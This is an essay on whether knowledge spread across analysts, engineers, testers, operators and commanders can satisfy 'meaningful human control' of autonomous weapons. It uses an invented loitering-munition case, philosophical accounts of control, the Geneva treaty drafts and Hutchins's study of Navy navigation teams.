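# Distributed Cognition and Organizational Knowledge as a Basis for Human Control of Weapons

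## Who knows what in a single attack

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, substantially determine when and against whom armed forces use force. It usually includes a knowledge condition, under which a use of force counts as controlled only if someone knows certain things about the weapon, the target and the circumstances. In practice, many people each hold part of that knowledge. An analyst may know where an enemy vehicle was last week, while a software engineer on another continent knows what kind of weather makes the weapon's camera unreliable, and the two may never have heard of each other.

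Two bodies of research bear on whether knowledge split up like this is good enough. Researchers in distributed cognition study how a group with its instruments can carry out a cognitive task that no member carries out alone, while those in organizational knowledge study what an organization can draw on through its members, records, routines and tools. The question has become more urgent since the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connected the strike with the wider worry about AI in targeting.

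### The steps of a planned attack

In military usage, *targeting* is the process of choosing targets and matching a response to them. US military doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the process into six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* uses nearly the same six. The Pentagon approved a new version of the US text in April 2026 with more room for AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). The Air Force has revised its own manual to follow a newer joint edition, with 50 changed definitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

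In the 2018 version, a planned attack starts with the commander, who states the objectives, ranks the kinds of target, sets criteria for identifying them and says what the force may do to them. Analysts then develop targets by working down from a whole enemy system, such as air defense, to its components and finally to a single site or vehicle. They open an electronic target folder for each candidate, which holds intelligence, planning data and legal notes. Regional commands keep a target database, the official record of sites from which their staffs develop strike targets.

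A photograph can show some of what goes into a folder, but usually not what the target does for the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that working this out "can often entail speculation". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell analysts to weigh a target's mobility, partly because information about a mobile target's location goes out of date.

The next step is sometimes target vetting, a check before a strike that the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA and the National Security Agency among the bodies that do it. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) found a warning in bold type in the same Pentagon targeting manual that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage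 to the United States and its allies.

Even so, the 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional. The commander requests it when there is a high risk that analysts have mischaracterized the target, or when civilians may also use the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies and leave the riskiest targets with too little attention. This is a reasonable argument about scarce analysts, but it relies on somebody suspecting a record before anybody checks it, so a record that is wrong but raises no suspicion may go through. An agency's doubts also do not bind the commander, and serve only to make the risk clear. NATO instead puts planned targets through a "quality control" in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the supporting intelligence.

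A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals.

Specialists called weaponeers choose the weapon. They enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's altitude, range and angle of arrival into computer models, which predict the weapon's effect or the number of weapons needed for a given effect. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorizing a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and they refer cases above a set level of expected harm to the secretary of defense or the president. They also caution that every estimate from this phase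 applies to one pairing of weapon and target under particular conditions, and that fairly minor changes can invalidate it.

Staff condense the target folders into briefs and summary worksheets, so much of the detail is gone by the time the commander approves, rejects or changes the prioritized list of targets. Planners have paired weapons with targets using nominal performance figures, but the unit that will carry out the attack may have newer or more specific ones. To address this, the doctrine calls for giving the unit the reasoning behind its task and a way to talk to the targeting staff.

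The unit plans its mission, checks that the target still matters and is still at its recorded location, and launches. Finally, staff assess the physical damage, whether the target still works, and the effect on the larger enemy system. NATO's assessment also includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

No single profession covers all of this. The U.S. Air Force describes strategists who know the context and the plan, operators with combat experience, intelligence staff who analyze the enemy's strengths and weaknesses, and military lawyers who interpret the rules. It adds that targeting needs many more specialties, but it does not name the people who built and tested the weapon, who finish most of their work before the six phases begin.

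### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

AI can enter an attack inside the weapon or inside the staff's computers, and the difference matters for who has to know what.

A US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The 2023 revision kept this definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). There is no internationally agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

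Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until they find something to attack. Bode writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that some of them recognize targets by computer vision and that a human usually approves the strike. But she also cites reports of Ukrainian forces using munitions that need no approval in the final stage. Very similar aircraft can fall inside or outside the American definition, depending on whether a person has to approve the last step.

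Decision-support software does not itself launch weapons. Bode divides its uses into describing (gathering and displaying data), predicting, and prescribing a course of action. The best-known platform of this general kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US military runs in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East, illustrated its appeal when he told Task & Purpose that his command used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" for lack of analysts.

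With advisory software, a person has at least a chance to compare the output with other evidence before using a weapon. An autonomous weapon makes its final classification of the camera image after launch, so whoever launches it needs to know beforehand how it will classify images in conditions that may not match any test.

The legal boundary between the two may shift. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A House committee's defense bill would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

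### A radar vehicle near a village

An invented case illustrates the division of knowledge. It covers a single engagement, meaning one use of a weapon against one target, from the choice of target to the weapon's effect.

A hostile radar vehicle stands beside a road two kilometers from a village. It guides the missiles of an air-defense battery, and the commander wants it out of action before friendly aircraft pass. The benefit of hitting it is fairly clear, and the U.S. Air Force uses disabling a fire-control radar as an example of an effect that planners can foresee fairly easily. The weapon is a loitering munition whose camera feeds a vehicle classifier, a program that engineers trained on labeled pictures to tell radar vehicles from other traffic. After the operator launches it, the munition circles over a stretch of the road and dives at the first vehicle that the classifier labels as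 a radar vehicle. Nobody approves the dive, so the weapon is autonomous under the U.S. definition.

Six facts bear on what will happen. All six are true, and at the start each has a single holder.

| | Fact | In this engagement | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A hostile radar vehicle is there | It stands beside the road, two kilometers from the village | Intelligence analyst |
| F2 | How old that record is | The latest image behind it is nine days old | Database manager |
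| F3 | The classifier's error rate in tested conditions | In clear air it took 2 of every 100 trucks for radar vehicles | Tester |
| F4 | What makes the classifier fail | Dust blurs outlines, and a tall load on a truck then resembles a raised antenna | Engineer |
| F5 | Today's dust and civilian trucks | Dust is blowing, and loaded civilian trucks are on the road | Operator |
| F6 | The purpose of the attack and the harm that would be acceptable | The aim is to blind the battery; damage to the road is acceptable, the death of a truck driver is not | Commander |

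Nobody in the table has been careless. The tester tested, the analyst analyzed, and the operator is looking at the right stretch of road.

### Knowing that, knowing how, understanding and testimony

The people in the table do not all know things in the same sense of the word.

A person *knows that* something is so when it is true, the person believes it, and the belief rests on good grounds rather than luck. Philosophers disagree about what makes grounds good enough, but this rough definition is enough here. The tester knows that the classifier mislabeled 2 trucks in 100 in clear air because the tester ran the trials and counted the errors. The analyst correctly believes that the vehicle is there, but on weaker grounds, a nine-day-old picture of something with wheels. If the vehicle drove off on the second day and happened to come back this morning, the analyst is right by luck. So whether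 anyone can rely on F1 depends partly on F2, which someone else holds.

*Knowing how* to do something is an ability. The operator knows how to launch the munition in a crosswind and hold it over the right part of the road. Someone could memorize the manual and still crash the first munition they launch, and a good operator might struggle to write down how they do it. Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is just more knowledge of facts, but either way, people generally acquire it by practice.

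*Understanding* is a grasp of why something happens and how its parts depend on one another. One sign of it is being able to say what would happen if conditions changed. The engineer understands that the classifier relies heavily on the outline of the antenna, and can therefore predict trouble in dust even though nobody ran a trial in dust. The tester has only the error rate and cannot make that prediction. But the engineer may not understand the classifier fully. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that an AI system may perform calculations that even its programmers and engineers find unintelligible. F4 is therefore probably an incomplete list of the ways the classifier can go wrong.

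*Testimony* is learning something from another person's spoken or written word. The commander has never watched a trial and knows the error rate, if at all, from the tester's report. The operator also relies on testimony, learning from the target folder that there is a radar vehicle on the road. Most of what anyone in this attack knows about the other people's facts comes from testimony. Testimony works well for passing on figures, but it passes on hardly any skill and tends to pass on understanding only in pieces. People can also drop the conditions attached to a figure. For example, the tester writes "2 in 100 in clear air", somebody shortens the report for a brief, and the commander reads "2 in 100".

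Suppose the commander does get that figure and tries to work out the risk to the truck drivers. If ten trucks pass under the camera before the radar vehicle comes into view, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being mistaken for it, the chance that the munition dives at a truck is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. That may already be too high for a commander who will not accept a driver's death. But the calculation does not apply today, because the 2 percent was measured in clear air and the air is now full of dust. The errors are no longer independent either, since the same dust blurs every truck. The engineer could explain this but does not know what the weather is like on the road, while the operator can see the dust and the trucks but does not know that the combination is dangerous. Even if the two of them talked, they could not put a figure on the risk, because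 nobody has measured the error rate in dust.

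## What control requires someone to know

The truck drivers on the dusty road are in danger partly because the engineer and the operator each have only half of the information needed to recognize the danger. Whether this also means that nobody controls the attack depends on how much someone must know to control it, and writers on autonomous weapons disagree about that.

Accounts of human control agree that the following case falls short. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon somewhere else. The person fires every shot without knowing what the weapon is hitting or why. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) use this case in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* to show what the word "meaningful" rules out. Accounts differ on what people must know, whether a single person has to know all of it, and whether correct information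 is enough or the person must also understand the weapon.

### Full awareness or sufficient information

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted the operator and the planners of an attack to have "adequate contextual information" about the target area and to know why a particular object had been suggested as a target, what the mission was for and what effects the weapon would have. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of robotic weapons, called for a commander or operator with "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" who could react to anything that had changed since the planning. This is the most demanding version of the requirement, because one person has to know everything about the area and keep that knowledge up to date.

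Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have attacked without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. A standard that hardly any attack in history meets cannot show what autonomous weapons change. They look instead at how armed forces use weapons now. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies only on sensor data, and a pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commanders who chose it. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count all of these as controlled.

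They draw three components of control from these cases. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have "sufficient information" about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

This version does not require any one person to know everything. Horowitz and Scharre say that no operator has to have "the complete picture", and that people may rely on others' decisions as long as this does not become "blind trust". Each person is then responsible for their own part. People seem to need only correct information about the target and the context. Horowitz and Scharre expect them to know more about the weapon, since they explain people's control over missiles they cannot recall by saying that trained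 operators clearly understand how the weapon behaves in certain environments and where its limits are.

In the radar attack, each person's part looks fine on its own. The danger comes from the combination of facts, and nobody is responsible for putting them together. The two writers could answer that an operator who has never heard about the dust problem does not understand the weapon's limits, so their condition is not met. That seems right, but control then depends heavily on whether the operator's training included what the engineer knew.

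### Understanding the aim, the weapon and the setting

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from human control over technology in general. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, "accurate information for the user", timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The information has to cover the outcome people want, the technology, and the context in which it will work.

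All six facts of the radar attack fit this scheme. The commander's purpose (F6) concerns the outcome, the error rate and causes of failure (F3 and F4) concern the technology, and the vehicle, dust and trucks (F1 and F5) concern the context. The age of the record (F2) matters because the user has to start the process while the contextual information is still relevant, and a nine-day-old picture of a vehicle on wheels may not be. Roff and Moyes also point out that predictable outcomes depend on understanding or controlling the context as well as on the technology. The classifier in the radar attack, for example, is fairly predictable in clear air but unpredictable in dust.

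They write that users "should understand" all three things, which takes more than accurate information. A user could memorize the tester's error rate without that kind of understanding. They allow more than one person to hold the knowledge, writing of "user(s)" and "a person or persons", and they expect different people to maintain the technology and to gather the information. But they single out whoever ties the information to the technology, and say that this person may be primarily accountable. In the radar attack, this would be the operator who launches or the commander who gives the order. They leave open how much of the other people's knowledge that person has to take in.

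Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, work out what a treaty would have to contain. They want human control to stop a malfunctioning weapon from breaking the law, to keep someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. To achieve this, they propose two design requirements. *Interpretability* means that operators can get enough information about the machine's data processing in a form humans understand. *Explainability* means that operators can get an account of why the machine suggests, or is about to take, a course of action. States would also have to train users to know the limits of autonomous targeting. This version of human control therefore requires the operator to understand the system during the attack.

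For Amoroso and Tamburrini, an operator's knowledge is not enough to secure human control. They rank the human role on five levels. At the top level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. One level down, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the bottom level, the weapon does everything after activation. They would require one of the top two levels by default, allow exceptions only by international agreement, and rule out the bottom level. The munition above the road belongs at the bottom level because nobody approves its dive, so they would not call its launch controlled, however well the analyst, tester and engineer inform the operator.

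Their position has a good reason behind it, since an explanation is of little use to someone who can no longer act on it. But a person who approves each dive helps only if they know or see something that the classifier misses. An operator looking at the same blurred picture might also mistake a tall load for an antenna. Knowing that dust causes this mistake would help, but the operator can learn that only from the engineer.

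### The tracing condition

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most exact account of who has to know. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to weapons, the theory becomes two conditions that must both hold. *Tracking* requires the weapon's behavior to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that someone can follow the behavior back to a person with the right kind of understanding.

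The idea of tracing comes from cases like the drunk driver. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too drunk to be responsible for anything, but the responsibility goes back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier choice to a chain of designers, programmers, commanders and operators. Somewhere in the chain there has to be "at least one human agent" who meets both of these requirements:

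- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold him or her to account for those effects.

The philosophers describe a case in which nobody meets the condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will take it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they lack training or experience with it. Together, the two groups meet every part of the condition, but the philosophers still conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, because one person must meet both (a) and (b).

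In this respect the tracing condition is stricter than the accounts that let several people share the knowledge. It is looser in other ways, since the person may be a designer who is nowhere near the attack and need only be in a position to understand. The standard is still understanding, though, so a commander who could only repeat the tester's figure would probably not meet it.

Whether anyone in the radar attack meets (a) depends on how specific it is. If it concerns the weapon in general, the engineer can meet it without ever having heard of this road. The engineer understood that dust confuses the classifier and that truck drivers could die as a result, but must also accept a share of the responsibility. If (a) concerns this use of the weapon on this day, the engineer fails, and so does everyone else in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's remarks about commanders suggest the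 specific reading. They adopt a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular battlespace, whether staff could shut it down at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can assess all of this just because official procedures tell them to.

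The two philosophers want (a) and (b) to meet in one person so that the chain includes people who are both able and motivated to prevent harm. A programmer who feels no responsibility has little motive to warn anybody, and a commander who does not know about the weakness has no reason to ask. But if the programmer did warn the commander, and the commander understood, the commander would meet both requirements. In practice, then, the tracing condition is partly a requirement that people in the chain talk to one another.

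### What the Geneva drafts ask of users

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Since 2024 a group of government experts under a Dutch chair has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as the talks go on.

Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes a description of autonomous weapons as weapons whose user does not choose, "or even know, the specific target(s)". The operator in the radar attack, for example, launches a munition at a kind of vehicle on a stretch of road and learns afterward which vehicle it hit. Requiring users to know the individual target would ban all such weapons, so a rule that permits some of them has to require more general knowledge of how the weapon sorts objects and what it is likely to encounter in a given place and period.

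The December 18, 2025, version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* prohibits using autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. Under the text, states should make sure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects. States should also train personnel to understand what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances they expect, and give them interfaces they can understand. A human also has to assess the legal obligations.

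These provisions call for both foresight and understanding, but they are vague about who must have them. One clause provides that the weapon's capabilities and limitations should be "understood by:", but then lists two measures instead of people. The first is testing. The second is guidance, training and instructions for operators and those in the chain of command, which suggests that they are the ones who should understand, though this is not explicit. In the clause on anticipating effects, "those responsible for their use" could mean each person individually, as in "the students passed the exam", or the group together, as in "the students carried the piano upstairs". On the first reading, the commander and the operator must each foresee what the munition may do in dust. On the second, it is enough that they can foresee it together. On both readings, the engineer and the tester are probably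 not among those responsible for the use, so what they know counts only if it reaches the users.

The draft also reduces how much anyone needs to know by directing states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. In clear air, the munition had about an 18 percent chance of diving at one of ten passing trucks. If the commander shortens the search so that only two trucks pass, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or about 4 percent, without anyone learning more about the classifier. Such limits partly substitute for knowledge, but they are less reassuring in dust, where the error rate for a single truck is unknown.

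An earlier version had gone further, requiring effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of this line in January 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which welcomed the four qualities, they were back in the draft report of July 2026. In the ICRC's description, however, they applied to the operation and functioning of the weapons, with no mention of whom these must be explainable to. The same draft called for testing in realistic and variable environments, a requirement that might have led someone to try the classifier in dust.

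The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The argument over its wording was mostly about control and judgment. In March, the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Greece accepted "control and human judgment" in place of a wording it preferred, on the understanding that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that such phrases create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) complained that the text no longer included phrases on human control and protection.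 Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less critical, finding that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations on.

None of this is legally binding yet. On November 21, 2026, the parties to the convention gave themselves a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Most states had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the parties could not agree on one. States have started developing rules but have not settled what users will be required to know, and because decisions require consensus, a single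 government can hold up any wording it dislikes.

### Steering the attack and blaming people fairly

Part of the disagreement arises because people want knowledge for two different reasons. Knowledge helps people steer an attack, so that the weapon hits the radar vehicle and not the trucks. It also makes blame fair, because it is usually unjust to blame people for harm that they neither foresaw nor should have foreseen. Horowitz and Scharre worry both about weapons that nobody can control and about an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible. Their real-world example is from the Iraq War in 2003, when an American Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

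Knowledge can help steer an attack without giving the operator or the commander any share of the blame if it goes wrong. Suppose the engineer adds a check to the munition's software that blocks the dive whenever the picture is too blurred. The engineer's knowledge about dust now protects the truck drivers, even if the operator and the commander never hear of it. If the check fails and a driver dies, it would be hard to blame the operator for not foreseeing this.

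Suppose instead that the commander reads the engineer's warning, sees the dust and orders the launch anyway. Blaming the commander is now entirely fair, but the drivers are no safer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar commander who, for military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They conclude that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands what it does. On their account, control is necessary but not sufficient for using a weapon well.

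Blame can also be fair when knowledge is missing. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon would have unpredictable results are morally responsible if they deploy it and it does unjust harm. A commander who learns only that nobody has tested the classifier in dust does not know how great the risk to the drivers is, but knows enough to be at fault for ignoring it. The commander also knows enough to exercise some control, by waiting until the dust settles.

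The difference matters when knowledge is divided among people and systems. A fact can help steer the attack even if it is held in a design, a checklist or another person's head, as long as it takes effect in time. Blame, however, falls on particular people and depends on what each of them knew. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, so naming a commander as responsible will not make a conviction fair, or easy to obtain, if the commander did not know the relevant facts. Having the knowledge in one person will therefore matter more to someone who cares mainly about blame than to someone who cares mainly about where the munition lands.

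### The argument that nobody is in control

With these versions in view, the worry about divided knowledge fits into four lines:

1. Controlling the radar attack requires knowledge of F1 to F6.
2. No single person has that knowledge.
3. Only knowledge held by one person counts.
4. So nobody controls the attack.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. It also extends to weapons that are not autonomous, since very little in the argument depends on autonomy. A pilot who bombs a planned target does not know everything that the analysts, weaponeers and lawyers know, and probably nobody else knows all of it either. Horowitz and Scharre would take this as a sign that the argument is wrong, because they reject any definition of control that excludes weapons people now use without controversy. This is some evidence against the argument, but it is not decisive, because armed forces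 may have had less control over their ordinary strikes than they thought. There are three ways to avoid the conclusion, each of which gives up or weakens a premise.

One answer is that a group can know things, and that its knowledge can count as well as a single person's. The "person or persons" of Roff and Moyes and the piano reading of the Geneva draft both allow this. Miller adds that human control is typically joint, because several people acting together set the mission, the rules of engagement and the operating procedures. But the six people in the radar attack already hold all six facts between them, and the munition may still dive at a truck. If that were enough for the group to know, group knowledge would be too easy to achieve to be worth requiring. A defender of this answer has to say what else must happen among the six, and how anyone could check that it has happened.

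Another is to argue that a single person does have the knowledge, because one person can know things through other people. In Miller's example, an analyst studies drone video of a man digging, correctly judges that he is planting a bomb, and tells the operator, who fires. The two share the aim that the man should die "if and only if it is known that he is laying an IED" (an improvised bomb). The operator has not analyzed the video but knows what the analyst knows from being told. If the commander in the radar attack could learn all six facts in this way, the second premise would be false.

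The drone case is easy because everything that matters fits into one sentence. In the radar attack, the commander would have to receive six reports and notice that the facts from the engineer and the operator are dangerous in combination. The commander could do this, and a good staff would point out the danger, but it gets harder with more facts and less time, which is why the length of Saxon's list matters. The commander would also be relying on the engineer's account of how the classifier fails, and it is doubtful that this amounts to the understanding the tracing condition requires. Nobody can tell the commander the error rate in dust, because nobody knows it.

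The last option is to weaken the first premise. Perhaps nobody has to know all six facts as long as the people and machines together reliably direct the weapon at the right targets. The tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, shows what this could mean. On Nozick's theory, a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Similarly, the munition would have to dive if the vehicle under its camera were a radar vehicle, but not if it were a truck. Because no classifier is perfect, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold. In clear air the munition spares 98 trucks in 100, and someone would have to decide whether that is good enough.

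Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It appeared to work well until someone examined how it worked and found that it had learned to recognize snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The munition's classifier has a similar weakness, since it relies on an outline that a tall load can imitate in dust. A classifier can do well in tests despite such a weakness if the tests leave out the conditions that expose it.

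Weakening the first premise does not remove the need for knowledge, because whoever launches a weapon without knowing that it is reliable is gambling, even if it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody has to verify that it does. They also keep the tracing condition alongside tracking. If the steering is reliable, the commander may not need to know how the classifier works, but somebody still has to know that it works in today's conditions, and nobody can know that until a tester has tried it in dust.

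## Hutchins's navigation teams and the idea of distributed cognition

If people and machines can reliably do a job together that no one person fully understands, perhaps nobody has to know all six facts for the radar attack to be under control. The best-known evidence that groups can work this way comes from US Navy ships. In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, then a civilian scientist at a Navy research center, began to study how crews find their position near land. He planned to study how individual sailors think, and only after his first study period at sea did he realize how much they divided the thinking among themselves. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) therefore treats the whole team as "a cognitive and computational system". The book's main ship is a helicopter carrier given the fictional name USS Palau, but the conversations are transcribed from real recordings.

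### One position fix

On the open sea, one person usually navigates. When a ship enters or leaves port, the crew needs to know its position much more often, and a team takes over. In his review of the book in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), Charles Bazerman describes up to ten people repeating the same cycle about every three minutes. At 10 knots the ship travels roughly 930 meters in that time, so a position is out of date almost as soon as the crew has it.

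The quartermaster of the watch starts the cycle by picking three landmarks on shore that also appear on the chart. A bearing taker stands on each side of the ship. When a crewmate signals over the intercom, the bearing takers aim telescopic sights, called alidades, at the landmarks and read off each one's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. The ship's electrically powered gyrocompass keeps the alidades' scales aligned with north.

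Say a lighthouse has a bearing of 290 degrees. The bearing taker speaks the three digits into the intercom. On the bridge, a recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud for the plotter. The plotter sets the angle on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart. Since the lighthouse lies at 290 degrees from the ship, the ship lies at 110 degrees from the lighthouse, so it must be somewhere on that line. The other two landmarks give two more lines, and the three lines form a small triangle around the ship's position, called the fix. The plotter then uses the fix, the ship's heading and its planned speed to predict where the ship will be next time (dead reckoning). This prediction also helps the crew choose the next landmarks.

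| Step | Who handles it | Form of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Quartermaster of the watch | A name and a symbol on the chart |
| Sighting | Bearing taker | A lighthouse in the sight, above a scale of degrees |
| Report | Bearing taker and recorder | Three spoken digits |
| Log | Recorder | Three written digits |
| Line of position | Plotter | An angle on the hoey, then a pencil line |
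| Fix | Plotter | A small triangle |
| Prediction | Plotter | A point farther along the ship's track |

Hutchins regards this movement of information from one medium to the next as the computation. The tools are part of it, because they replace a hard problem with an easy one. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter that Hutchins published in 1990, gives the example of the "three minute rule". The rule lets a sailor find the ship's speed without algebra, though it doesn't improve the sailor's ability to do algebra. The sailor divides the number of yards the ship covered in three minutes by 100 to get its speed in knots, so a ship that covered 1,000 yards is doing about 10 knots.

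Nobody on the team does the whole computation, mostly because one person can't get to both sides of the ship and the chart table within three minutes. The steps are not too hard for one person, and *Piloting*, a chapter of a standard navigation manual, notes that civilian navigators must often take and plot the bearings themselves. On the Palau, a senior sailor may understand everyone's job, but Bazerman says that no one is aware of everything going on at any given moment. For example, the plotter works out where the ship is without having seen the lighthouse, using digits from a bearing taker who doesn't know the ship's position.

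However, Giere points out in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* that the navigator, and perhaps an assistant, knows the position first and then tells the others. So the team divides the work of finding the position, but one person comes to know it by relying on everybody else. In the radar attack, nobody has the navigator's role, and the facts about dust and loaded trucks never reach a person who concludes that the launch is dangerous.

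### How the crew catches its mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, so an observer who looked only at the finished positions would not have suspected that there had been many.

Part of the explanation is geometry. Two lines on a chart nearly always cross, so two bearings seem to give a position even if one is wrong. The third line makes such an error easier to detect. Suppose a landmark two nautical miles away has a bearing of 045 and the bearing taker says 054. The plotter's line then misses the ship's real position by 2 × sin 9°, about 0.31 nautical miles (580 meters), and the three lines form a suspiciously large triangle.

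This check can miss a compass error, which shifts all three bearings by the same angle. The lines usually still fail to meet, but if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines meet at a single point in the wrong place. Agreement between readings is therefore good evidence only when the readings could have gone wrong separately. Dust on the road causes the same problem because it blurs every truck at once.

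The other part of the explanation is the way sailors learn the job. According to Seifert and Hutchins, people can catch an error only if they have access to it, know enough to see that it is wrong, have attention to spare and look at the task from a suitable perspective. New sailors start by gathering readings and later move on to processing them. Information travels along the same route, apparently not by design, so the people who receive bearings have usually taken them themselves and have a good idea of what can go wrong.

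In one example, a novice had to say how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbor at 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbor entrance. The novice measured four hours' travel from the entrance and marked a point far out to sea. A more experienced quartermaster watching objected that a ship that went there could not be back by 1600. The quartermaster recognized the familiar problem that the novice had solved by mistake. If the ship was one hour from the harbor, for instance, it had three hours to spare and could spend half of that going farther west.

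Sailors can help in this way only when they see or hear one another's work. The crew speak the bearings aloud, and each member seems to take responsibility for any part of the process he can contribute to. In a forum thread titled *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner who saw this work on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 adds that a second team outside the bridge plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and in case visibility suddenly got worse.

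Seifert and Hutchins also describe weaknesses in the system. Bearing takers often behave like "meter readers", reporting a number without thinking about the direction it stands for, and so miss errors they could easily have recognized. The researchers suggest showing them the full circle of directions instead of a small part of the scale. A heavy workload is another danger, since a busy crew probably makes more errors and has less attention left for catching them. Some ships assign a qualified navigator, the evaluator, to watch the others without doing any of the computations. This leaves one fewer skilled person to do the computations, but makes someone responsible for checking whether the answer fits the world outside.

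### The loss of steam and of the gyrocompass

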